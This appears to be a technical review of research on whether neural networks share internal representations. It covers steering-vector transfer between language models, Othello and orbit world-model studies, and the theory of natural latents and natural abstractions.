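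Similarity and causal transfer diverged most clearly when Grant compared recurrent networks with transformers on the basic task. Grant measured similarity with CKA and with representational similarity analysis, which correlates two networks' lists of distances, much as Laakso and Cottrell did. Accuracy was low when Grant swapped the networks' hidden states, but both measures gave higher values than that result would suggest.

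This is because the two kinds of network count differently. A recurrent network carries one state from step to step, so the count has to be in that state, and replacing the state changes how many responses follow. The transformers have access to the whole sequence so far, and earlier work had found that they recompute the count at every step, so replacing one state has little lasting effect. The count can be readable from both networks' states even though only the recurrent network relies on its state to carry the count forward.

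This result depends on where the states are swapped. Another version of Grant's method swaps the states at every step up to a chosen point, which suits networks that keep using their earlier states. A causal role belongs to a particular place in a computation, and two networks may perform the same function in different places.

Similarity scores can also be too low. Representational similarity analysis gave a low score for the input vectors of two recurrent networks that differed only in their starting weights, although swaps worked well. Much of this seems to be an artefact of correlating the *ranks* of the distances, because the score was close to its maximum when Grant correlated the distances themselves.

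Within a single network, a swap could change the count as expected in all three tasks. Swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well, so those networks apparently represented number differently.

Grant also trained recurrent networks on arithmetic, which required tracking a running total and the number of operations left. The count in the counting networks could be exchanged with the number of operations left, but it was much harder to exchange with the running total. Restricting the totals to the same range of numbers helped a lot, but the running total was still harder to exchange. For these networks, a number that goes up or down by one at a time seems to be different from a number to calculate with, although a person would call all three quantities numbers. The study used only a few networks of each kind, all of them small.

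Grant fine-tuned copies of a small DeepSeek language model on either toxic or harmless text. Swaps worked better between two toxic copies than between a toxic copy and a harmless one. But they worked about as well between a harmless copy and a toxic one as between two harmless copies, so the method could not identify a harmless copy by comparing it with other harmless ones.

### Moving steering directions between language models

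Nobody knows what algorithm large language models use for most tasks, so researchers usually use a simpler test of causal roles in these models. They find a direction in the model's internal state, called a steering vector, and add it to the state during a run to change the model's behaviour, for example to make its answers more positive. They often compute this vector by averaging the states for texts that have some property and subtracting the average for texts that lack it.

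If M is a linear translator from Model A to Model B, then a steering vector d in A becomes Md in B. If adding Md to B's state has the same effect as adding d to A's, this is evidence that the two directions play the same role in their models.

Several groups successfully transferred steering vectors between models in 2025, mostly within families of models from one developer. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* took vectors from a smaller Gemma model that change the language of its responses and moved them to a larger one. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a linear map between two models' output vectors for words and used it to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with vectors from much smaller Llama models. In most cases, the transferred vectors had effects similar to those of the originals. *Linear Representation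 Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also maps vectors from small models to large ones, but its formula adds the translator's constant term to the result. This is odd because a steering vector is the difference between two states, so the constant cancels when both states are translated and subtracted. The sycophancy direction that Jiralerspong and Bricken moved from Llama to Qwen was a harder case because different companies had trained the two models.

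A concept that is easy to read in another model may be harder to change. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both with truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. A probe is a direction whose dot product with the model's state is used to detect a concept. The best direction for detecting a concept was not the best one for steering towards it. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close as the best probes to the difference between the model's average states with and without the concept.

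The networks with the state (a, b) show how this can happen. In the first network, a probe can predict the output perfectly from b, but changing b has no effect on the output. Real models are less extreme, but a probe can still detect a concept from anything that tends to accompany it, whether or not later layers use that information.

Sadeghi and Becker then moved both kinds of direction, probes and steering vectors, between models using linear maps fitted on neutral text. They set the steering strength so that every vector disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. Probes from another model kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons. The gap was often modest or uncertain, and nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the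 criteria they had set in advance. But the gap almost always went the same way, which suggests that tests based on reading concepts overestimate how far those concepts play the same causal role in different models.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, make the strongest case for shared causal roles. Instead of comparing the states that inputs produce, they compare the effects that changes to those states have on the output. For each word t, they compute

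v = Jᵀu

where u is the vector that the model's last layer uses to score the word, and J records how a small change to the state at a middle layer alters the final state, averaged over many texts. The result v is the direction at that middle layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word.

They did this for 23 language models from five families and compared how the models arrange these directions. In late layers, the average CKA between models from different families was 0.78. Some of this agreement was already present in the output vectors u, which had a CKA of 0.64 by themselves. They then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to move the vectors for 300 other words from one model to the other. Steering with the rotated vectors had 92% of the effect of steering with vectors moved by the best unrestricted linear map.

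The rotation also worked between language and vision. Murphy and Brostow took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a text-only Llama model, rotated it into the space of a model that describes pictures, and added it to that model's internal state for a photograph of a dog. The model then described an elephant. Because that model had learned from pictures paired with text, they repeated the test with image classifiers trained without text. When they added a language model's rotated vector for a class not used to fit the rotation, that class's score rose above almost all the others. Vectors from the classifiers could also steer language models.

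This is much better evidence than a retrieval score, because it shows that matching directions have matching effects for words the rotation was not fitted on. The classifier result also rules out paired captions as the explanation, although people chose the classes and labeled the photographs. But each vector is defined by the word it promotes, so the test covers only the last part of a concept's causal role, from the middle of the model to the output. It doesn't show that the same inputs activate the concept in both models, or that both use it in the same way when they reason. A model could have a direction that makes it output "elephant" without using that direction to work out whether an elephant would fit through a door.

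The 92% is also not directly comparable with Sadeghi and Becker's results, because it is a share of what an unrestricted map achieves, while they compared each transferred vector with the target model's own vector. Truthfulness is also a less concrete target than a single word.

### Several causal accounts can fit one network

Even perfect accuracy on interchange interventions may not determine how a network works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions and searched exhaustively for explanations. One network had two middle layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms can compute this. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true or only the second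 is.

Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by searching the network for places that might hold each one's intermediate steps. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the network that gave perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 in networks with two units per layer to 3,700 in networks with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but not to one.

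These networks are far simpler than a language model, and a model that must use the same units for thousands of tasks may allow fewer competing explanations of how it works. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

Geiger and colleagues ran into a version of the problem in a pretrained language model. They trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the sentences differ in a single word, as with "dog" and "mammal". When they swapped part of the model's state between inputs, the results perfectly fit the hypothesis that the model stores whether the first word implies the second. Closer inspection showed that this part stored the identities of the two words, with no separate representation of the relation between them.

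For some purposes, it doesn't matter which account is right. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful if it lets people predict and control a network, and a steering vector that works in a second model meets that standard. But a claim that two models share an ontology is about which variables they have. If one network fits two algorithms with different variables, finding that two networks both fit the first doesn't show that they divide up the problem in the same way.

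The problem gets worse if the map between a hypothesis and a network is too flexible. The network that reports whether p and q are both true has only four states, one for each combination of inputs. Suppose someone proposes that it stores two other facts, whether exactly one input is true and whether q is true. These also determine the answer, since both inputs are true when q is true and it is false that exactly one input is. We could use a lookup table to label each state with its values for these two facts, then change one value and give the network the state with the new label. Every swap would produce the predicted output, even though only the table computes whether exactly one input is true.

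A rotation can't do this, because the four states form the corners of a square and "exactly one input is true" holds at two opposite corners. However we rotate the square, exchanging a single number fails on some of the swaps. Restricting the map to rotations therefore rules out the false hypothesis here, but it would also rule out a true one if a network stored a variable along a curve.

Hernandez and colleagues checked whether their stitching maps were too flexible by repeating the stitching with untrained networks. Accuracy was low except at a few points near the input or the output, so the maps weren't powerful enough to solve the task alone. The same control would be useful for interchange interventions. If a search for matching variables does nearly as well on an untrained network, its success on a trained one is probably due to the map.

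## Tests in games and simulations where the world is known

Nobody has a full description of the world behind a large language model's training data, so researchers can usually compare two models only with each other. In a board game or a physics simulation, they can also calculate the true state at every moment and check whether that state is what the models share. They can change the rules and the vocabulary independently, which is impossible with English.

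### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white pieces on a 64-square board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's pieces, which then change colour. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model on only lists of moves, and found that decoders could read the board from its internal states with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that linear decoders also work if they label the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

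Yuan and Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended this work to seven language models and tested whether the models' states match one another. They fitted a rotation between the final-layer states of two models, first using matched examples from 1,000 games and then using no matched examples. Both times they used software that Conneau and colleagues had written for word translation. The table gives the average cosine similarity after the rotation, in per cent. The "championship" games come from real players, and a program generated the synthetic games by making legal moves.

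| Models | Championship, paired | Championship, unpaired | Synthetic, paired | Synthetic, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Bart | 81.4 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 91.3 |
| GPT-2 and T5 | 83.0 | 76.4 | 85.0 | 80.1 |
| Bart and T5 | 69.2 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-2 and Mistral | 90.3 | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.6 |
| Bart and Mistral | 88.0 | 96.1 | 79.1 | 97.2 |
| Llama 2 and Mistral | 80.1 | 76.2 | 74.2 | 72.6 |
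| Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 | 84.2 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 84.9 |

Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models have learned similar features of the board. They consider this "considerably stronger evidence" of a world model than the earlier decoding results.

### Problems with the Othello scores

The paper's tables and algorithms support a weaker conclusion than the one it draws. The models in the table had trained on only 20,000 games, and their top choice was an illegal move 15% to 18% of the time on championship games and 27% to 38% on synthetic ones. Bart and Mistral, which have the highest alignment score, chose illegal moves in about a third of synthetic positions. With the full set of nearly 24 million synthetic games, every model's error rate fell below 0.1%, but the paper gives no alignment scores for these more accurate models.

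Choosing squares at random would produce far more illegal moves, so the models had learned something about the game. But they may not have shared an accurate representation of the board. A model can track the move number and the occupied squares from the list of moves alone, without learning that pieces change colour. Two models that tracked only these things could still have very similar internal states.

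The way pairs are selected for the score is also a problem. After the first fit, the software builds a dictionary of the best-aligned pairs and fits the rotation again. In the method of Conneau and colleagues, these are pairs of vectors that are each other's nearest neighbours. Yuan and Søgaard's printed algorithms compute the final cosine from the vectors left after this selection, but their text describes it as an average over the test set, so it isn't certain that they scored only selected pairs.

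If they did, a high score wouldn't show that the right states match. Suppose a translator sends one model's state after each move exactly to the other model's state one move later, so that move 10 maps to move 11. Every translated vector then exactly matches one of the other model's states, and the average cosine over the selected pairs is 1, even though every match is wrong. A retrieval test would catch this, but the paper doesn't report one.

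Selection might also explain why the unpaired score is higher than the paired one in five of the 14 comparisons. A sound method can do better without pairs. Conneau and colleagues translated 66.2% of English words correctly into Italian without a dictionary, compared with 63.7% for the best method that used one, and they checked the answers against real translations. But for Bart and Mistral on synthetic games, the unpaired score is 18 points higher. It is hard to see why removing the correct matches would help that much if the score measured correct matches.

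Yuan and Søgaard also did not align any untrained models, so the scores have no baseline. This matters particularly for Llama 2 and Mistral because, according to the paper's appendix, training changed only a small add-on to each model and left the other weights fixed. The aligned versions had no earlier training on language, so if they were trained the same way, most of their weights were still random.

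In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) include the kind of baseline that Yuan and Søgaard's work lacks. They trained one network on two versions of Othello and fitted a linear decoder for each. A decoder consists of 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each square. After rotating one decoder to match the other, they found an average cosine of 0.98 between the directions for one pair of versions. But randomly shuffled decoders also reached 0.68 after a rotation. In 512 dimensions, any set of 192 mutually perpendicular directions can be rotated exactly onto any other such set, so a fit to a few hundred vectors can look good by chance. Yuan and Søgaard's rotations had to fit many more vectors, which makes a good fit by chance less likely, but measuring how much less likely would require a baseline.

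The paper's abstract and introduction also report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", described as a model identifying the right board positions without being taught them. No experiment or table in the paper gives this figure. The closest result is a set of pictures in which the square most similar to a model's chosen move is next to it on the board. That could come from the statistics of play, since every legal move in Othello is next to a piece already on the board.

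The alignment scores don't use the true board. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so researchers could bring the true board into the test by comparing games that do. If two models share a representation of the board, each should have similar internal states for these games, and a translator should preserve that similarity.

### One game in several languages

In an earlier study, *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) varied the language instead of the model. They trained single networks on Othello games written in two or more artificial languages. In the simplest kind of language, each square has one invented name. In another, each name has one to three parts, and in a third, it consists of a row and a column. The underlying games are the same, and every game uses one language throughout.

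Hua and colleagues tested whether a network represents the board in the same way for both languages by training a decoder on games in one language and using it unchanged on games in the other. With two simple languages that had no names in common, the decoder identified only 53% of squares correctly, compared with about 97% in the language it was trained on. One shared name raised the figure to 82%, and two raised it to 97%. With the more complicated languages, it took four shared names to reach that level.

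Shared names could link two languages through a third. When languages A and B had four names in common, and B and C had four others, a decoder carried over between A and C with 97% accuracy. Even in a network trained on 20 languages with no names in common, some groups ended up with a common representation, but the researchers couldn't control which ones.

In some cases the decoder reconstructed the board almost perfectly but with black and white swapped. Hua and colleagues counted these cases as successes because a colour-swapped board contains the same information. That is reasonable for testing whether the network reuses its representation, but the swap is also an example of the symmetry problem in unpaired translation.

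A common representation was not enough for learning in one language to carry over to the other. Hua and colleagues first trained networks on games that all began with the same three moves, then trained them further on more varied games in only one of the languages. The networks got better at that language but not at the other, even when the two had eight names in common and the decoder worked well on both. Improvement carried over only after they changed the task so that the network always answered in a single common vocabulary.

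The networks used the common representation in both languages. When the researchers edited the board inside a network using the other language's decoder, its predictions changed almost as accurately as with the right language's decoder. The failure to transfer therefore probably lies in how the network turns a board into named moves. The extra training could improve that step for one set of names without affecting the other. Similarly, two models could share a representation of the current state and still respond differently to further training.

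### A rotation hidden by the decoder test

Hua and colleagues used each decoder unchanged, so two copies of the same board representation would fail their test if one were rotated relative to the other. Results from Chawla and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in the mOthello networks with no shared names.

Chawla and colleagues trained a network on ordinary Othello and on a version with scrambled names for the squares, which they call Iago. The two decoders had an average cosine of 0.98 after a rotation, as quoted earlier, but only 0.03 without one, which is no better than chance. The researchers then fitted one rotation to the network's states for matched games and tested it on new ones. They gave the network a game in the ordinary vocabulary and rotated its internal state partway through. When they did this at any layer except the last, the network predicted the corresponding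 Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, it did much worse than random guessing.

This is strong evidence that a translator can preserve the causal role of a state as well as its position. But it doesn't distinguish shared concepts from shared statistics, because scrambling the names leaves every pattern in the games unchanged. The same network also processes both languages, so the result may not hold for two networks trained separately.

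### Similar boards under different rules

To separate states from rules, Chawla and colleagues kept the vocabulary and changed how pieces behave. In a version called NoMidFlip, a move that traps a line of pieces changes the colour of only the two pieces at the ends of the line. The same list of moves can lead to different boards in NoMidFlip and the original game.

The decoders for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in most of the network's early and late layers, even without a rotation. Adding the direction for "this square is mine" from one game's decoder changed the network's predictions in the other game about as effectively as adding the direction from that game's own decoder. The network evidently represents the current board in much the same way for both games, although the boards change by different rules. If two separate models were related like this, a translator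 could match their board representations almost perfectly, but its success would be weak evidence that they had learned the same rules.

The differences appear mainly where the games conflict. The more often the rules gave a square different colours, the more its directions differed between the two decoders. Chawla and colleagues also found a few components in the middle of the network that distinguish the games. When they disabled these, the network's total probability for legal moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but its probability for moves that were legal only in the *other* game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%. A test on ordinary games would barely detect the change, so a translator could get a high average score despite a similar failure.

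### Models that predict physical change

Othello models predict moves, but a world model in the fuller sense also predicts what an action will do. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (August 2026), Li, Ma and colleagues compared models of this fuller kind in five simulated environments, with tasks that included moving through a maze, pushing a T-shaped block and handling a rope.

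Each model has two parts. A fixed image encoder, trained beforehand on other data, turns a video frame into vectors. A predictor learns to forecast the next frame's vectors from recent frames and actions. The predictors all had the same basic design, but the encoders came from different families (DINOv2, SigLIP, MAE and ResNet). The researchers measured how many nearest neighbours two models shared for the same scenes.

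Predictors could be alike simply because their encoders were. To check this, Li, Ma and colleagues measured the overlap between the raw encoders, between the predictors after one round of training, and between the predictors after ten. The overlap was usually lower after one round than between the raw encoders, so the predictors had not just kept the encoders' geometry. It then often rose between the first and tenth rounds.

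They also considered whether this rise meant that each predictor was drifting back towards its own encoder. That would have increased the overlap between predictor and encoder within each model, but the overlap generally didn't rise, and it often fell for the rope and for a task with loose grains. So at least some of the similarity seems to have come from learning to predict, which most studies of convergence can't show. However, the later rise was a recovery from a drop, so the predictors didn't necessarily end up more alike than the encoders had been at the start.

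The models with a ResNet encoder remained an exception. They consistently overlapped least with the others, and in most environments they were also worse at planning. In the maze, though, the ResNet model reached its goal 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the four DINOv2 models. A model can evidently plan reasonably well without closely matching the others' geometry.

Li, Ma and colleagues also stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. In the maze, these hybrids succeeded 72% to 90% of the time. In a harder environment with a wall, hybrids that began with DINOv2 or SigLIP layers succeeded 42% to 64% of the time, but those that began with MAE layers almost never did. The researchers attribute this to MAE's weaker planning there. They connected the layers with small non-linear networks, so the successes are weaker evidence that the models'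 spaces are similar than successes with a rotation would be.

Their main measure of stitching success is also generous. It divides a hybrid's success rate by the *product* of the two original models' rates. If each original succeeded 70% of the time, a hybrid that succeeded 49% of the time would get a perfect score.

The predictors for each environment learned from the same kind of data with the same objective, so shared statistics and bias could explain their similarity just as well as shared concepts. The simulators contain the exact position of every object, so the researchers could have checked whether the shared part encodes those positions. Instead, they only compared the models with each other and measured how well the models planned.

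### What good predictors can share without the board

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model uses the true state to generalise, rather than whether the state can be decoded from the model. They gave each Othello board in a small set a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a model further on 100 examples. A model that generalises by board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often give different answers for different boards.

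This test covered five architectures, with and without earlier training on Othello. For the transformer, the earlier training made almost no difference to how consistently it treated identical boards (0.703 with training and 0.708 without, where 1 is perfect), but it lowered the score for separating different boards from 0.843 to 0.624. In the other four architectures, the earlier training improved the first score but lowered the second.

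The models were more likely to give two different boards the same answer if both allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. This is consistent with the earlier decoding results, because a model can contain information about the board without relying on it when it learns something new.

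Two such models could both group positions by their legal moves. Suppose two boards allow the same moves but have different colours in one corner. Both models might represent the two boards with nearly identical states, and a translator could match those states perfectly. Swapping states between the models could also produce the right moves. But neither model's states would reliably indicate which colour was in the corner, or which player was ahead if the corner decided that.

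This is only a possibility, because Vafa and colleagues didn't translate between models. If it were true, the models would still share something real about the game, because legal moves follow from the rules. Their shared ontology would be coarser than the board and shaped by what the training task rewards.

### Orbits, forces and ellipses

In the same study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a search program to find the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each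 of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance.

Two models like this might agree closely on where every planet will go next even if neither has a law of gravity. They could instead share rules of thumb for continuing a curve, and a translator might easily convert one model's rules into the other's.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to the format of the data. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols stood for nearby places. A linear decoder recovered the coordinates from the transformer's vectors for those symbols with an R² of only 0.86, and a model can hardly calculate gravity without accurate distances.

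Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make long predictions more stable. They then varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, linear decoders could read the dimensions and orientation of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). With two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9). The paper calls the 100-position model Keplerian and the two-position model Newtonian. Both could predict orbits, but the Keplerian model was more accurate over long periods.

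These readings don't prove that either model calculates with these variables, since the researchers didn't change them inside the models to see what happened. But the readings suggest that one design choice can change which variables a model represents best, even when the world and the training data stay the same.

The two models resemble the navigators with different notebooks. In these simulations the sun's pull and the time between observations never change, so two successive positions are in principle enough to determine the whole ellipse. The force depends only on the planet's current position. Each model therefore receives enough information to determine the other's variables, and even a linear decoder recovers about 90% of their variation. Liu and colleagues didn't try to translate between the models. A translator could plausibly do well on a retrieval test even though one model represents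 forces most precisely and the other the shape of the orbit.

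## What would count as evidence for natural abstractions

If design choices mattered everywhere as much as they did in the orbit simulations, we would expect separately trained models to divide the world differently. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that they mostly won't, because the structure of the world leads a wide range of learners to the same summaries of it.

### The hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the hypothesis, which combines three claims:

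- **Abstractability:** For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
- **Human compatibility:** These summaries are mostly the concepts that people use.
- **Convergence:** Many different kinds of learner arrive at roughly the same summaries.

In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, Wentworth illustrates the first claim with a water bottle. The bottle contains a vast number of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Noise wipes out nearly all the other details before they can affect anything across the room. Wentworth has a theorem that, in worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours, the only information that survives over long distances is information that each step passes on almost perfectly.

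Each claim needs its own evidence. Translation between AI models is mainly evidence about convergence, since two models could converge on concepts that no person uses. The review *Natural Abstractions* also separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions, and either could be right without the other. In 2022 Wentworth acknowledged that the mathematics did not yet address which kinds of agent would converge.

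He supports human compatibility with an argument from how babies learn words. There are 512 possible pictures made of nine black or white squares, and 2⁵¹² ways to sort them into apples and non-apples. A learner with no preference among these ways would have to see the label of every picture. Babies learn "apple" from one or two examples, so they must already favour a small number of ways to divide up the world. This is a good argument that people share abstractions, but weaker evidence that the abstractions come from the world, because babies also share a human brain.

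### Alice, Bob and natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell start from Quine's doubts about translation and ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. In their setup, agents Alice and Bob observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two well-separated chunks of a gas. Each agent uses a hidden variable, called a latent, to explain what the parts have in common.

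The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. It also assumes mediation, which means that once we know an agent's latent Λ, one part gives no further information about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, even though she doesn't know what Bob's latent is. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has one exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to determine it:

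Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is the standard example. We can estimate a gas's temperature from either chunk of the gas, and once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing about the details of one chunk from the details of the other.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Let M be any latent that mediates and R any variable that is redundant. Once we fix the value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal R. Suppose that, given that value of M, R takes a certain value with probability p. The probability that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both take this value is p², because they are independent, and also p, because they are always equal. So p² = p, which holds only if p is 0 or 1. This is true for every value of R, so M determines R.

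So if Alice's latent is redundant, Bob's latent determines it, whichever mediating latent Bob uses. Nothing weaker than redundancy would guarantee this. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which satisfies mediation because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about X₂ from it. X₁ must therefore determine Alice's latent. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine Alice's latent too, and these two requirements together are redundancy.

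The guarantee holds in only one direction, since Bob's latent may contain information that Alice's doesn't. If both latents are natural, each determines the other. But the function that connects them could be very complicated, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it.

### Two bits that usually agree

An invented case shows how agents with identical predictions can fail to translate. Let X₁ and X₂ each be a single bit, with these probabilities:

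| | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | 45% | 5% |
| X₁ = 1 | 5% | 45% |

The bits agree 90% of the time. Alice's latent is the first bit and Bob's is the second. Both latents satisfy mediation, for the reason just given. Both agents accept the same table, so no observation could favour one latent over the other.

If Bob's bit is 1, Alice's is also 1 with a probability of 90%. The uncertainty that remains about Alice's bit is

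−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

out of a possible 1. No translator can guess her bit correctly more than 90% of the time, however flexible it is and however many matched examples it has, because Bob's latent doesn't contain the rest.

A third agent might believe that both bits copy a hidden coin, each with a 5.3% chance of error, which produces the same table. The hidden coin isn't a natural latent either, even though it sounds like a deeper explanation, because neither bit determines it.

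Suppose each observation consists of two bits. One is a coin toss that appears in both observations, and the other is random and private to that observation. The shared toss is a natural latent because we can read it off either observation and nothing else connects the two. Every mediator must contain it, so Bob's latent determines the toss whether he uses the toss alone, all of X₂, or an encrypted copy of all the data. If he uses all of X₂, translation from Bob to Alice is perfect, but translation from Alice to Bob loses the private bit in X₂. If he encrypts the data, a rotation would probably fail to translate his latent into Alice's, even though the theorem guarantees that a translation exists.

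### When the conditions hold only roughly

Exact natural latents are rare. If every combination of X₁ and X₂ has a nonzero chance of occurring, then f₁ and f₂ must agree on every combination, which is possible only if both always give the same constant. A little noise in the copied coin toss would be enough to cause this.

The theorem therefore has an approximate version, which measures errors in bits. The redundancy error is the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent after seeing only one part (whichever part leaves more). The mediation error is how much information X₁ still gives about X₂ once we know Bob's latent. The uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is then at most

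mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Every possible bias is equally likely beforehand. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. This is about what we would expect, because the two majorities are likely to differ only if the coin's chance of heads is within about 0.03 of one half. That range covers 6% of the possible biases, and within it the majority is close to a fair coin toss, which has 1 bit of uncertainty. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the batches, so by the theorem it determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

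The majority is nearly redundant, but it isn't a natural latent because it doesn't mediate between the batches. If the first batch had 900 heads, we would expect about 900 in the second, and if it had 550, we would expect about 550. Knowing only that most flips were heads doesn't distinguish these cases. The bias is much closer to being a natural latent, since both batches give nearly the same estimate of it.

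Whether a latent is natural also depends on how we divide up the data. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of 1,000 rolls of a loaded die. We can learn very little about how the die is loaded from one roll, but a lot from 500, so the loading is close to natural if the two parts are the first 500 rolls and the last 500. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have agreed on such a division.

A large data set can be divided in a huge number of ways. Even ten dogs can form 1,023 groups. Robert Adragna points out that any group of dogs shares the information in "dog", but a smaller group, such as grey dogs with three legs, shares that and more. A theorem about how one latent translates doesn't predict which of the many candidates a model will learn.

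*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* discusses a further problem with the condition that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. Real models agree only approximately, and approximate agreement may not be enough. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are recordings of 10 million random bits each. Alice is certain that they are unrelated. Bob thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that X₂ is a copy of X₁. The probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most one in a million.

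Alice has nothing to explain, so her natural latent is a constant. Bob's latent has to contain the whole recording whenever there is a copy, which averages 10 bits under his probabilities. Alice's constant reveals none of those bits, yet Bob's latent satisfies redundancy to within about 0.00002 bits and mediation exactly. The guarantee can therefore fail badly even when two agents' predictions almost never differ noticeably.

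### Why successful translations don't prove naturalness

Alice's guarantee covers every Bob who satisfies the theorem's conditions. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use it to find concepts that will survive into future theories, so Bob could be a future physicist. Experiments can only test Bobs that already exist, and so far most of those tested have been transformers trained on similar text.

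Natural latents can be translated between agents, but so can some latents that aren't natural. Two agents that both use the first bit in the table above translate perfectly, although that bit isn't a natural latent. If ten networks all picked it because it came first in their input, all 90 translations between them would succeed. Only an agent that used the second bit would reveal the problem.

In principle, a failed translation is more informative than a successful one. If Alice and Bob make the same predictions, both latents mediate, and Bob's doesn't determine Alice's, then that single case is enough to show that Alice's isn't natural. But it is hard to establish that no translation exists. Many vec2vec runs fail even between models that other runs translate successfully. A flexible translator trained on plenty of matched examples would give a more reliable negative result than one trained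 on unpaired data.

Even a proven natural latent doesn't have to correspond to anything real, because mediation and redundancy depend only on the probabilities of the data. Star sign, for example, could be close to a natural latent of horoscopes if either half of a horoscope reveals the sign and the sign explains most of what the two halves have in common.

Natural latents also make the shared-ontology and shared-statistics explanations less distinct, because a natural latent is a statistical pattern that any agent explaining the data must capture. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, the physical world is full of such patterns and real learners find them.

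### Sharks, dolphins and squid

Learners might also converge because of what they have in common. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit compares concepts to body shapes. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but look alike because both need to swim quickly and efficiently. But their shape also depends on having a spine. Squid, which don't have one, hunt in the same water and look very different. Kulveit expects learners to converge when they face similar data and pressures, and some of that agreement to disappear when those conditions change.

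Some of the pressures are close to universal. Any physical learner has limited memory and energy, so it benefits from compressing its description of the world. Kulveit estimates that describing every atom in an apple would take about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a few numbers, such as the apple's position and momentum, are often enough. Kulveit therefore expects aliens to have arithmetic, geometry and some notion of a solid object. If they also lived at our scale, they would probably have concepts of containers and obstacles, and if they studied human data, they would probably have concepts of chairs, money and promises.

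Kulveit's main evidence for the other half of the view comes from altered pictures that fool image classifiers. These pictures made much more sense to people once the classifiers had to work at several resolutions.

One reader replied that Kulveit hadn't clearly explained how a feature of the world differs from a concept that all learners under similar pressure use. On this view, nearly every learner faces the pressures that matter, which are to predict well and to use few resources. Another reader compared the two hypotheses to wings and the physics of flight. Wings evolved several times because of that physics, so the convergence and the constraints that cause it are parts of one phenomenon.

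This is a good reply when every learner faces the constraint. But the altered pictures suggest that the universal pressures may not be enough, since the ordinary classifiers also had to predict well with limited resources. Researchers can therefore apply Kulveit's distinction by removing one shared constraint at a time and seeing which concepts the models still learn.

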